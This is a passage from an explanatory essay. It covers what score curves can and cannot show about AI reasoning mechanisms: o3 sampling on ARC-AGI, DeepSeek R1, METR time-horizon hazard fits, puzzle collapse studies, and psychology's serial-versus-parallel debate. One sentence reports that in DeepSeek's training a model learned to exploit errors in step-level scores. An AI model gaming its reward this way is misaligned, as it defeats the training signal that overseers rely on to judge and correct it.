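On the semi-private puzzles, the average sample was equally long at both compute settings. The extra compute therefore went into more samples rather than longer or deeper ones, and it raised the score by about 5 points for each tenfold increase. That part of the curve looks like repeated sampling. The public puzzles fit this pattern less well, because their average sample was only half as long at the higher setting, and ARC Prize does not explain why.

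This evidence does not rule out a search inside each sample. Fifty-six thousand tokens could be one long chain of thought or the total for many short branches. ARC Prize also did not say how the system turned 1,024 samples into an answer. The system may have used an evaluator model, as Chollet supposed, or taken a vote.

The cost estimates on this curve have since changed. In January 2025, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* listed the two semi-private runs at $20 and $3,400 per puzzle. The original report now gives $26 and $4,560 for the same runs, after a change in the price used for the estimate.

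Forethought also questioned the comparison between o1 and o3 because nobody outside OpenAI had seen them tested at the same cost. The high-compute o3 run used over a thousand times as much compute as the cheapest o1 run, and OpenAI had trained this o3 on part of the benchmark's public training set. Its higher score could therefore reflect a new mechanism, a larger budget or familiarity with the puzzles. In April 2025, OpenAI stated that o3 outperformed o1 at equal cost and delay, which shows that o3 was more efficient but not whether it used a new mechanism.

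### What the developers disclosed

OpenAI's staff consistently described a single language model. On the day o3 was announced, OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese wrote that o1 was "just an LLM trained with RL" and that o3 came from scaling up the same training, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*. The earlier o1 announcement described a model that learns to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, three of o1's developers discussed backtracking within the chain of thought.

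If these accounts are accurate, any search or decomposition in o1 takes place in the text that the model writes. They don't cover what a program around the model may do, which can be a lot, as OpenAI's fullest disclosure shows. That 2025 paper, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, describes how two systems tackled the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest.

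For o1-ioi, a version of o1 with further training in programming, engineers built a procedure that divided each problem into the subtasks in the official scoring guide and sampled 10,000 programs for each. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs written by the model, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. Once a subtask was solved, it also discarded candidates for harder subtasks that were inconsistent with the solution. So people chose how to divide the problems, and some information did pass from one subtask to the next. The system scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for 50 random submissions. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, it scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold.

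For o3, the engineers dropped the subtasks and the grouping. They drew 1,024 samples per problem, submitted the 50 that used the most compute, and scored 396. OpenAI credits strategies that o3 learned in training, and gives an example of the model writing a slow but simple program to check the answers from its fast one. This is direct evidence of checking within a chain of thought, though one example does not show how much of the score depended on it. OpenAI concludes that o3 did not need hand-made strategies, but the result still relied on repeated sampling and on contest rules that count the best of 50 submissions.

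The strongest evidence that tree search was not necessary came from a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME with single samples, compared with 79.2% for o1. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, was trained only with rewards for correct answers and proper formatting, and its score on the same test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training as its chains of thought grew longer. Neither model needed a program to manage branches when answering.

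DeepSeek had tried tree search and reported why it gave up. The team prompted the model to mark the separate steps of its reasoning so that a search could branch between them, guided by a value model that estimated how promising each partial solution was. The team trained both models on the answers found and planned to repeat the cycle, as AlphaZero does. But text has far more possible continuations than a chess position. When the team limited how far the search could extend each step, the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. It also depended on the value model, which was hard to train well.

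Scoring individual steps had failed for related reasons. Steps were hard to define and to check, and the model learned to exploit errors in the scores. DeepSeek cautioned that these failures do not show that such methods cannot work, and reported that tree search could still improve answers when guided by a ready-made value model. *DeepSearch* (2025) later supported that caution by building a modified tree search into reinforcement learning. The search compares partial solutions across the whole tree to choose which one to extend.

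DeepSeek also compared R1 with GPT-4o, which gained only 4 points on the AIME from a vote among 64 samples. It attributed the small gain to independent samples not building on each other. The comparison cannot establish this, because the two models differ in much more than how they use compute. R1's score also rose with voting, from 79.8% to 86.7%, so a model that backtracks in its own text can still benefit from repeated sampling.

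### Which guesses survived

The guess that o1 writes one long chain of thought has held up best. It agrees with what OpenAI's staff have said, and R1 shows that a model of this kind can reach the same score. That does not prove o1 works the same way, since different mechanisms can produce equal scores. ARC Prize suspected in September 2024 that o1 used search, but by January 2025 it listed o1 under "no search", while noting that the classification was speculative.

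Two stronger claims were wrong. Scores like o1's did not require tree search at answering time. R1-Zero also learned without chains of thought labelled by human experts, which Chollet had written that systems such as o3 depend on, and it scored 14% on ARC-AGI, close to R1's 15.8%. ARC Prize itself concluded that human labelling was unnecessary in areas where answers are easy to verify.

Outsiders now have practically no way to test Chollet's central claim that an evaluator guided o3 through a search. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that the o3 it released was a different model with less compute for answering. The released version scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting. ARC Prize thought a single ordinary chain of thought could hardly explain the higher score and suggested "advanced sampling", again as speculation.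 The high scores of December 2024 therefore came from a system that outsiders cannot run. They have not seen its raw reasoning, and OpenAI has not described how it combined samples.

Open-weight models make the outer layer easier to establish. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes many candidate programs in parallel. The system then groups the programs by behaviour and holds a tournament between the groups. Its score on the programming olympiad rose steadily with the number of candidates and reached gold-medal level. The reason for the rise is known because the researchers built the procedure and varied the number of candidates themselves.

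OpenAI's disclosures about o1 and o3 date from 2024 and 2025, and they do not establish how the frontier models of late 2026 use their compute. Methods have changed since then, according to The Information's *New Reasoning Strategies Sweep Through OpenAI, Other Developers*. Neither the o1 plot nor a similarly shaped curve from a newer model can show whether the newer model searches or merely samples. That requires other evidence about the model itself.

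## Reading a mechanism from how scores fall with difficulty

Score-versus-difficulty curves have led to a different kind of inference, about whether a model recovers from its mistakes. Suppose a task is a chain of *n* steps, a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and a single error ruins the whole task. The chance of success is then

$$S(n)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\approx e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

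A model with a 1% chance of error at each step completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and almost no thousand-step tasks. Its chance of success halves with every 69 extra steps, so it has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. Its hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step if it has not failed already, stays at 1% throughout the task.

Someone who finds an exponential fall in real data might infer that the tasks are chains of steps and that the model rarely repairs its errors. The best-known argument of this kind uses data from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do.

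### A half-life for AI agents

METR's test suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR timed several skilled people and averaged their successful attempts, and for the rest it relied on experts' estimates. An AI agent, meaning a language model with tools and a program that runs it, then attempts each task several times, and a script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each agent, METR fits a log-logistic curve,

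$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success falls. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, which METR calls its 50% time horizon.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Horizons for 80% success were roughly a fifth as long, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

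In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an exponential curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of METR's two, might be enough to describe METR's results. Across six agents, the exponentials fitted about as well as METR's curves overall, better for some agents and worse for others. If the curve is exponential, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

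Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that the tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". But Ord had not run a formal statistical comparison, and cautioned that the pattern might not hold on other tasks.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would have given about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that the curve might combine people of different ability.

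### A hazard that appears to fall

A Weibull curve extends the exponential by letting the hazard rate change with task length. With *h* again as the 50% horizon, it is

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

The hazard rate is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1), so it is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found a *k* below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. For AI agents, *k* was about 0.6 and had changed little as models improved, while for people it was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for three solvers that all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

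| Time a person needs | Constant hazard, *k* = 1 | *k* = 0.6, as for AI agents | *k* = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 94% | 86% |
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

The falling hazard is a comparison between different tasks. It does not by itself show that an agent that survives the early stages of a task has understood the problem and becomes less likely to fail, or that people are better still at staying on course. METR's curves record whether each attempt passed and how long a person would have needed, but not when anything went wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this length measures difficulty, not the time an agent spends. A two-hour task in the suite is also not the first half of a four-hour one, so saying that the hazard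 falls "as a task goes on" assumes that longer tasks are like shorter ones with more steps added.

The data do not settle the shape of the curve either. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's comparison. Ord still leaned towards the Weibull as more plausible, but pointed out that the choice matters a lot, because the length of task that an agent can complete 99% of the time is twenty times shorter on the Weibull than on the log-logistic. In both curves, the failure rate on very short tasks shrinks as a power of their length, so a modest difference in the exponent has little effect near 50% but a large one at a failure rate of 1%.

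In a later note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) compared a wider range of curves, each time leaving out one family of similar tasks and predicting the results on it. A log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every model predicted best. The Weibull, the original curve and a flexible local regression all did about equally well.

The same note shows how results on very easy tasks can affect the estimated horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR changed the model's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate dropped to 9 hours, even though the change could only improve the record. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The horizon was uncertain anyway because the suite contained few tasks that long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra,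 2026) gives a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Unequal tasks

Ord had already given a reason why a constant hazard might not look constant, in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Some tasks are probably riskier per minute than others, and averaging over them makes the aggregate hazard fall, as it did for the success rates in the section on independent sampling. Sergei Bernstein proved a continuous counterpart of Hausdorff's theorem in the 1920s. It implies that every Weibull curve with *k* of at most 1, and every log-logistic curve with β of at most 1, is exactly an average of exponentials. Most of the curves for AI agents are in this range, so although Hamilton's result rules out one constant hazard shared by all the tasks, each task could still have a constant hazard of its own.

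METR's results show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time.

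Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If human time were all that mattered, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all passes or all failures, but 83% were.

This counts against the idea that agents fail through random errors they can't recover from. An agent that fails the same task six times out of six more likely lacks something the task requires. If "always" means solving a task in at least 90% of attempts and "never" means at most 10%, the hazard per hour of human time differs by a factor of more than twenty between GPT-5's easy and hard tasks of similar length. With that much variation between tasks, the combined curve could easily have a *k* of 0.6 even if each task's hazard were constant.

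Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve, because a task whose length is overestimated is easier than others of its supposed length, and one whose length is underestimated is harder. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of four. By a rough calculation, if every length were as uncertain as the guessed ones, a constant hazard would look like a Weibull with *k* around 0.8. Measurement error could therefore explain part of the gap between 0.6 and the constant-hazard value of 1, but not all of it.

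It is also unclear whose time the axis represents, because the average leaves out people who failed and a task's time depends on who happened to attempt it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting the failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend over the years is much more reliable than the horizon lengths.

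The comparison with people has an extra problem because their own successful attempts determine the length of most tasks. An unusually fast solution shortens a task's measured length, while failed attempts don't affect it. The human curve is also an average over individuals, whereas each AI agent has its own curve. The difference between 0.37 and 0.6 may reflect better error correction, but this comparison can't establish that.

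### Puzzles of known size

Puzzles avoid some of these difficulties because researchers can generate as many as they like and set the size exactly. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that were trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The models had to add up *n* numbers, decide whether *n* brackets were properly nested, decide whether a string of *n* ones and zeros had an even number of ones, or find the item at a given position in a list of *n* items. *n* ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 puzzles at each size.

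For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

$$p(n)=p_\infty+(p_0-p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

where *p*₀ is the accuracy at size zero, *p*_∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very large puzzles, and ν sets how slowly it falls. In addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. If every number is a step at which the model may slip, the smallest model loses about 4% of its remaining chance of success at each number and the largest about 0.3%. Doubling the number of parameters made ν about 1.6 times larger.

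This looks like the chain of fatal steps, which is a reasonable account of addition. The study is weaker evidence for the exponential, because Laber and colleagues assumed that form and compared only two versions of it, one with the same *p*_∞ for all models and one without. The exponential fit the addition results well, but a Weibull might have too.

Even a true exponential would not show that errors are fatal. Consider the string of ones and zeros. A model that goes through it keeping track of "even" or "odd", and slips with probability ε at each symbol, gets the right answer if it makes no slips, but also if it makes two, because the second cancels the first. Its accuracy is

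$$p(n)=\tfrac12\left(1+(1-2\varepsilon)^n\right)$$

Accuracy falls exponentially towards 50%. With ε = 1%, the model is right 57% of the time on 100 symbols, compared with 37% if any slip made the final answer wrong. A model that guessed "even" or "odd" after losing count would also approach 50%, so we can't use that limit to tell cancelled errors from guesses.

The bracket puzzles also have two possible answers, but on large puzzles the smaller models' scores approached zero while the larger models' scores approached 50%. Laber and colleagues found that the smaller models often gave no answer at all. The program stopped each attempt at 75,000 tokens and counted unfinished reasoning as wrong. Some of the fall in scores as puzzles grew may therefore come from unfinished attempts rather than from mistakes the models didn't repair.

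### A collapse and its critics

The best-known use of such puzzles is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In another, pairs of travellers cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.

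The models did well up to a certain puzzle size, beyond which their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Including the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt hardly helped. The Apple researchers concluded that these models had not acquired general problem-solving abilities.

Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which originally listed a Claude model as co-author. Lawsen made two main objections. First, the shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for *N* disks takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, so large instances may not fit within the output limit, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short for this reason. Second, the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the test counted such cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a short program that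 prints the moves, models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Lawsen later explained that the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes.

The objection about the river puzzle is decisive for the unsolvable cases, since we can't learn anything about a model's reasoning from its failure to solve them. The objection about output length explains less. At ten tokens per move, a 15-disk solution would require over 300,000 tokens, far above the limit of roughly 64,000. But a ten-disk solution requires only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at around ten disks.

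A later replication by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), supports this mixed conclusion. When the researchers included only solvable river puzzles, the models solved ones with more than 100 pairs. The models still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. The voting system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, described earlier, has since solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes over a million moves. It relied on the program around the model as well as on the model.

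A collapse in scores also reveals little about how a model searches. Someone who can try 1,000 random routes through a maze finds the exit 98% of the time if there are 8 forks, 62% with 10, 22% with 12 and 6% with 14. Repeated sampling on a fixed budget therefore looks reliable at first, then suddenly fails as the number of forks grows. An exhaustive search with a fixed budget would fail in much the same way once the maze had too many routes to check.

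### Three shapes from one set of results

The Tower of Hanoi also shows how much the shape of a curve depends on the measure of difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of getting each move wrong and never recovers from an error. Suppose also that a person takes ten times as long when the number of moves quadruples, perhaps because long solutions are tiring and hard to keep track of. The third column is invented, and the last is calculated from the error rate.

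| Disks | Moves | Time a person needs | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 6 minutes | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 1 hour | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10 hours | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 100 hours | 2% |

These scores come, by construction, from a model that makes unrecoverable slips at a constant rate per move, so they form an exponential with a constant hazard rate when plotted against the number of moves. When the same scores are plotted against the number of disks, success collapses between 8 and 12 disks and the hazard rate doubles with every disk, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the model's reasoning breaks down. Plotted against human time, they form a Weibull curve with *k* close to 0.6, whose hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the model gets more dependable the longer it works.

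Real measures of difficulty are uneven in this way. Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people answering them from the same results. In its basic form, the chance *p* that system *j* solves task *i* satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\alpha_j-\beta\,\theta_i$$

where α is the system's ability and θ the task's difficulty. They then estimated how θ depends on human time across METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rose nearly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On held-out tasks, curves that allowed for this flat stretch scored better than straight ones on all 12 of the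 researchers' measures.

The hazard rate falls almost to zero between 2 and 30 minutes and then rises again. This makes little sense as a description of how an agent works, but it would make sense if the suite's 20-minute tasks happen to be about as hard for AI systems as its 3-minute ones. Hamilton's *k* barely changed from model to model, which also suggests that the curve's shape depends largely on the tasks. The shape could instead come from a weakness that all language models share, and fitting more curves to the same data would not show which explanation is right.

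How long a task takes humans sometimes hardly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extends METR's method to other fields, and excludes benchmarks on which doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half of the models. Nguyen and Fithian mention video understanding as a field where METR found only a weak relationship between task length and success.

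Even when a puzzle's size is known, its difficulty can be plotted on several axes. In Laber and colleagues' lookup task, the length of a correct answer grew only as *n* to the power of 0.52 to 0.57, so the risk of an error can't be constant both per token and per list item. A constant risk per token would make accuracy against *n* follow a Weibull curve with *k* of about 0.55, while a constant risk per list item would make it follow an exponential.

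Named levels of difficulty are even less informative. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) reports one model's error rates on logic-grid puzzles as 8.5% for small puzzles, 11% for medium, 22% for large and 80% for extra large. The labels don't specify where each level falls between a grid of two houses with two attributes each, which has four possible arrangements, and a grid of six houses with six attributes each, which has about 10^17. If the levels were evenly spaced on a chart, accuracy would appear to collapse at the last one, but that spacing would be arbitrary. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scale from "trivial" to "human hard", which can rank puzzles but gives no distances between them.

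### What a fall can show about error recovery

Suppose an experiment has avoided all of these problems. The steps are equal and countable, every unrepaired error is fatal, and success falls exponentially with the number of steps. Even then, the shape does not show that the model recovers poorly. If it makes an error with probability ε at each step and repairs a share *r* of its errors, its chance of success is

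$$S(n)=\bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

A model that makes errors on 1% of steps and never corrects them has the same curve as one that makes errors on 10% of steps and corrects nine out of ten, because the curve measures only the rate of uncorrected errors. Ord's inference of poor recovery from a constant hazard therefore needs an additional premise about how often agents make errors, including the ones they correct.

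Measuring that error rate separately would supply the premise. If a model gets 99% of single steps right, it should complete only 13% of 200-step tasks if it never repairs an error. If it completes 60% instead, it must be repairing about three quarters of its errors, provided that any unrepaired error makes the task fail and that steps are no easier in a long task than on their own. If it completes fewer than 13%, something about long tasks makes errors more likely at each step, perhaps because the model loses its place in a long text or because an early mistake leads to later ones. The test uses the height of the curve at a known number of steps, so it works even when the shape is uninformative.

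Researchers can run this test on the Tower of Hanoi or long addition, where every step is known, but it is much harder to run on METR's suite. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts. Such a task has no fixed list of steps to count, and solving it normally involves making and repairing errors. An agent with a long horizon on these tasks must either avoid serious errors or repair most of them, but researchers can't tell which from its horizon.

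## How psychologists met the same problem with response times

Starting in the 1960s, many psychologists measured how a person's response time grows with the number of items in a task. They wanted to know whether people handle the items one at a time (serial processing) or several at once (parallel processing). At first they inferred the answer from the shape of the resulting curve, and it took them years to accept that both kinds of processing can produce the same shape.

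### A straight line and its first explanation

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students a series of one to six digits, one at a time, and then a test digit a few seconds later. The students pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it hadn't. Each extra digit in memory added about 38 milliseconds to the average response time, on top of roughly 400 milliseconds that did not depend on the number of digits. A straight line accounted for 99.4% of the variation in average response times, and the students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials.

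Sternberg concluded that the students compared the test digit with the remembered digits one by one. If each comparison takes a time *b* on average, and seeing the digit and pulling the lever take a time *a*, the response time with *s* digits in memory is

$$T(s)=a+b\,s$$

A student who stopped at the first match would need only (*s* + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the answer was yes, so the line for "yes" would be half as steep as the line for "no". But for two or more digits, the slopes were practically equal. Sternberg therefore proposed that the scan always runs through the whole series, even after finding a match.

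Sternberg also tested some parallel explanations. If all the comparisons started and finished together, extra digits would cost no time. If they start together but finish at different times, the student has to wait for the slowest, and the slowest of six tends to take longer than the slowest of two. When the comparisons are independent and each takes an exponentially distributed time with mean *b*, the average wait is

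$$b\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1s\right)$$

This rises, but ever more slowly. Other distributions give a faster rise, so Sternberg calculated an upper limit on the rise for independent parallel comparisons of any kind. The observed times rose faster than that limit.

### A parallel process with the same line

That calculation assumes that a comparison takes the same time whether it runs alone or alongside five others. Psychologists call this unlimited capacity, and people may not have it. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, Townsend (1990) recounts how several researchers, including himself, showed around 1970 that a parallel process with limited capacity can produce Sternberg's straight line.

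Suppose a comparison takes 40 milliseconds on average when it has the person's full capacity, again with exponentially distributed times. With three digits in memory, all three comparisons start at once, each at a third of full speed. Any particular one would take 120 milliseconds on average, but the first of the three to finish takes only 40. The other two then share the capacity, and one of them finishes after another 40 milliseconds on average. The last comparison has the full capacity and takes 40 more. The average total is 120 milliseconds, the same as for three comparisons made one after another.

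| Digits in memory | One at a time | All at once, sharing a fixed capacity | All at once, each at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| 2 | 80 ms | 80 ms | 60 ms |
| 4 | 160 ms | 160 ms | 83 ms |
| 6 | 240 ms | 240 ms | 98 ms |

The second and third columns agree for any number of digits. If the serial comparisons also take exponentially distributed times, the two processes predict the same spread of response times around each average, so more trials would not distinguish them. If the person waits for every comparison to finish before answering, the lines for "yes" and "no" have equal slopes in both cases. Sternberg's calculation excluded only the process in the last column. Townsend proved that serial and parallel processes of this kind can imitate each other, and theorems from the later 1970s extended the result to wide classes of serial and parallel models.

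A rising line therefore shows that capacity is limited, but processing the digits one at a time is only one possible reason. A flat line is much more informative because it counts against serial processing. To produce one, a serial process would have to speed up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of digits, from 40 milliseconds with one digit to under 7 with six, which Townsend considers unrealistic. Coverage curves have a similar asymmetry, since a rising hazard rate of success rules out independent sampling but a falling one is compatible with both sampling and search.

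Townsend complained in 1990 that researchers were still treating rising response-time lines as proof of serial processing, often because they found the serial account simpler. But simplicity is hard to measure, and it can also favour the parallel account. When the line flattens with practice, as it does in some tasks, a parallel theorist can say that the same process has gained capacity, while a serial theorist has to suppose that practice has replaced one kind of process with another.

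### What a slope is good for

The dispute arose again in research on visual search, where people look for a target among other items. Many researchers took a near-zero slope of response time against the number of items to mean that people spot the target without directing attention to it, and a positive slope to mean that attention moves from item to item.

Kristjánsson (2015), in *Reconsidering Visual Search*, varied only how people responded. Eight people looked for an odd item among 10 to 32 shapes, such as a white ring among white disks and black rings. In one condition they pressed one key if the target was present and another if it was absent. In another they pressed a key only if it was present and otherwise waited. In the ring search, when the target was present, response times rose slightly with the number of shapes in the first condition and fell in the second. The slope of response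 time against number of shapes is usually taken to show how attention works, which would mean that attention worked differently on identical displays because the response rule changed. Kristjánsson concluded that slopes are an ambiguous measure of attention.

In *Visual Search Revived*, Wolfe (2016) agreed that a slope cannot show whether a search is serial or parallel. In a large collection of results from Wolfe's own laboratory, slopes formed a continuum with no gap between two kinds of search. But Wolfe defended slopes as measures of efficiency, with a thought experiment in which a person looks for the name of a capital city among other words. Each extra word adds reading time. Spelling the words backwards makes the slope steeper because each word takes longer to read. If half the words are red and the person knows that the capital is in black, the slope halves. Asking a harder question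 about the city after the person finds it raises the whole line without changing its slope.

If only one word is black, the slope drops to zero although the person still reads words one at a time. This is consistent with Townsend's asymmetry, because the process as a whole is not serial: to find the black word directly, the person must take in the colours of all the words at once. A flat line counts against handling every item in turn, but it does not show that each stage of the task is parallel.

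Wolfe also questioned Kristjánsson's comparison. In two of the three tasks, errors rose more steeply with the number of shapes when people responded only to targets. People who make more errors tend to be faster, which would flatten the response-time slope. Kristjánsson replied that differences remained after correcting for errors by dividing the average time by the share of correct answers. Townsend (2016), in *A Note on Drawing Conclusions in the Study of Visual Search*, called this correction rough and wanted evidence that it was good enough.

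Townsend answered that slopes mainly indicate capacity and are a poor test of whether processing is serial or parallel. This is closer to Wolfe's position than the tone of the dispute suggests, since both accept that a slope can measure how much time each extra item adds. Townsend's more damaging objection is that many of the curves may not be straight. A logarithm fits some of them better, and the slope of a straight line fitted to those curves depends on which numbers of items the researcher tested.

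Wolfe thought search was probably a mixture of serial and parallel processes, and recordings from animals give this some support. Li, Kadohisa and colleagues (2020), in *Distinguishing between parallel and serial processing in visual attention from neurobiological data*, analysed the activity of neurons in two monkeys that saw two objects for half a second and had to look towards a target. Different neurons tended to respond to different objects early on, as in parallel processing, but later tended to respond to the same object. The analysis assumes that a neuron responds to only one object at a time, and a search between two objects is very small. But if the process does change within half a second, neither "serial" nor "parallel" would describe the whole trial.

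### Learning curves that averaging smooths

Response times also fall as people practise a task, quickly at first and then more slowly. For decades, psychologists described this with a power law, in which the average time after *N* rounds of practice is

$$T(N)=A+B\,N^{-\beta}$$

The main alternative is an exponential,

$$T(N)=A+B\,e^{-\alpha N}$$

where *A* is the best time that practice can achieve and *B*, α and β are positive constants. In the exponential, every round removes the same fraction of the improvement still to come. In the power law that fraction shrinks, so a theory of learning has to explain why people become worse at improving.

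In 2000, Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that the power law often appeared only because researchers averaged people who learn at different speeds. Most individual curves were closer to exponentials. Coverage can similarly follow a power law when averaged over problems of unequal difficulty. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues (2018) accept this criticism but point out that both formulas assume that gains shrink steadily from the start. A delayed exponential, which allows for a slow start, fit better in most of the tasks they reanalysed.

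Forgetting raises the same problem. Tribukait and Eiken (2015), in *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, spun 27 people in a centrifuge with a swinging cabin, which gave them a false sense of leaning sideways. In the dark, each person repeatedly set a glowing line to what felt horizontal, while the sensation faded over several minutes. An exponential fitted the vast majority of individual records better than a power law. Tribukait and Eiken warn that pooling people whose memories fade at different rates can create a power law that describes none of them. They add that one person's forgetting could also follow a power law if several memory traces fade at different rates, so separating the data by person may not remove all the mixing.

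Averaging can also hide sudden changes. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, examined 25,280 learning curves from users of an online brain-training service, each with 500 scores on one of four games. The averages followed a single power law almost perfectly, but most individual curves were better fitted by two or three power laws in sequence. Performance dropped at 78% of the breaks between power laws, but within 50 games the new curve had usually passed the level the old one would have reached. Because people reach these breaks at different times, the average does not show them.

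Donner and Hardy interpret the breaks as changes of strategy, in which a person gives up a familiar method for one that is worse at first and better later. This is plausible, but they had no record of anyone's strategy. In simulations, their procedure also found breaks in 18% of curves that had none and missed every break in 22% of curves that had some. After they subtracted measurement noise, a single smooth curve explained 86% of the variation and allowing for breaks raised this to 91%, so the smooth curve was already a fair summary of most people's data.

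Their data do not support the exponential either. Joining exponentials instead of power laws made the fit very slightly worse. Psychologists have spent decades on the choice between these two formulas, but in this very large data set it mattered much less than whether a curve had breaks, which no fit to the averages could have revealed.

### Experiments that separate the two

Adding more items to memory changes both the number of comparisons and the capacity available for each. Factorial experiments avoid this confusion by keeping the number of items fixed and slowing the processing of particular ones. Suppose a person must check two items, A and B, and each check normally takes exactly 100 milliseconds. One manipulation, such as dimming A, adds 50 milliseconds to the check of A. A second adds 50 milliseconds to the check of B. The experimenter measures the response time in all four combinations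 and calculates

$$I=T_{\text{both slowed}}-T_{\text{A slowed}}-T_{\text{B slowed}}+T_{\text{neither}}$$

| Process | Neither slowed | Only A or only B slowed | Both slowed | *I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check after the other | 200 ms | 250 ms | 300 ms | 0 |
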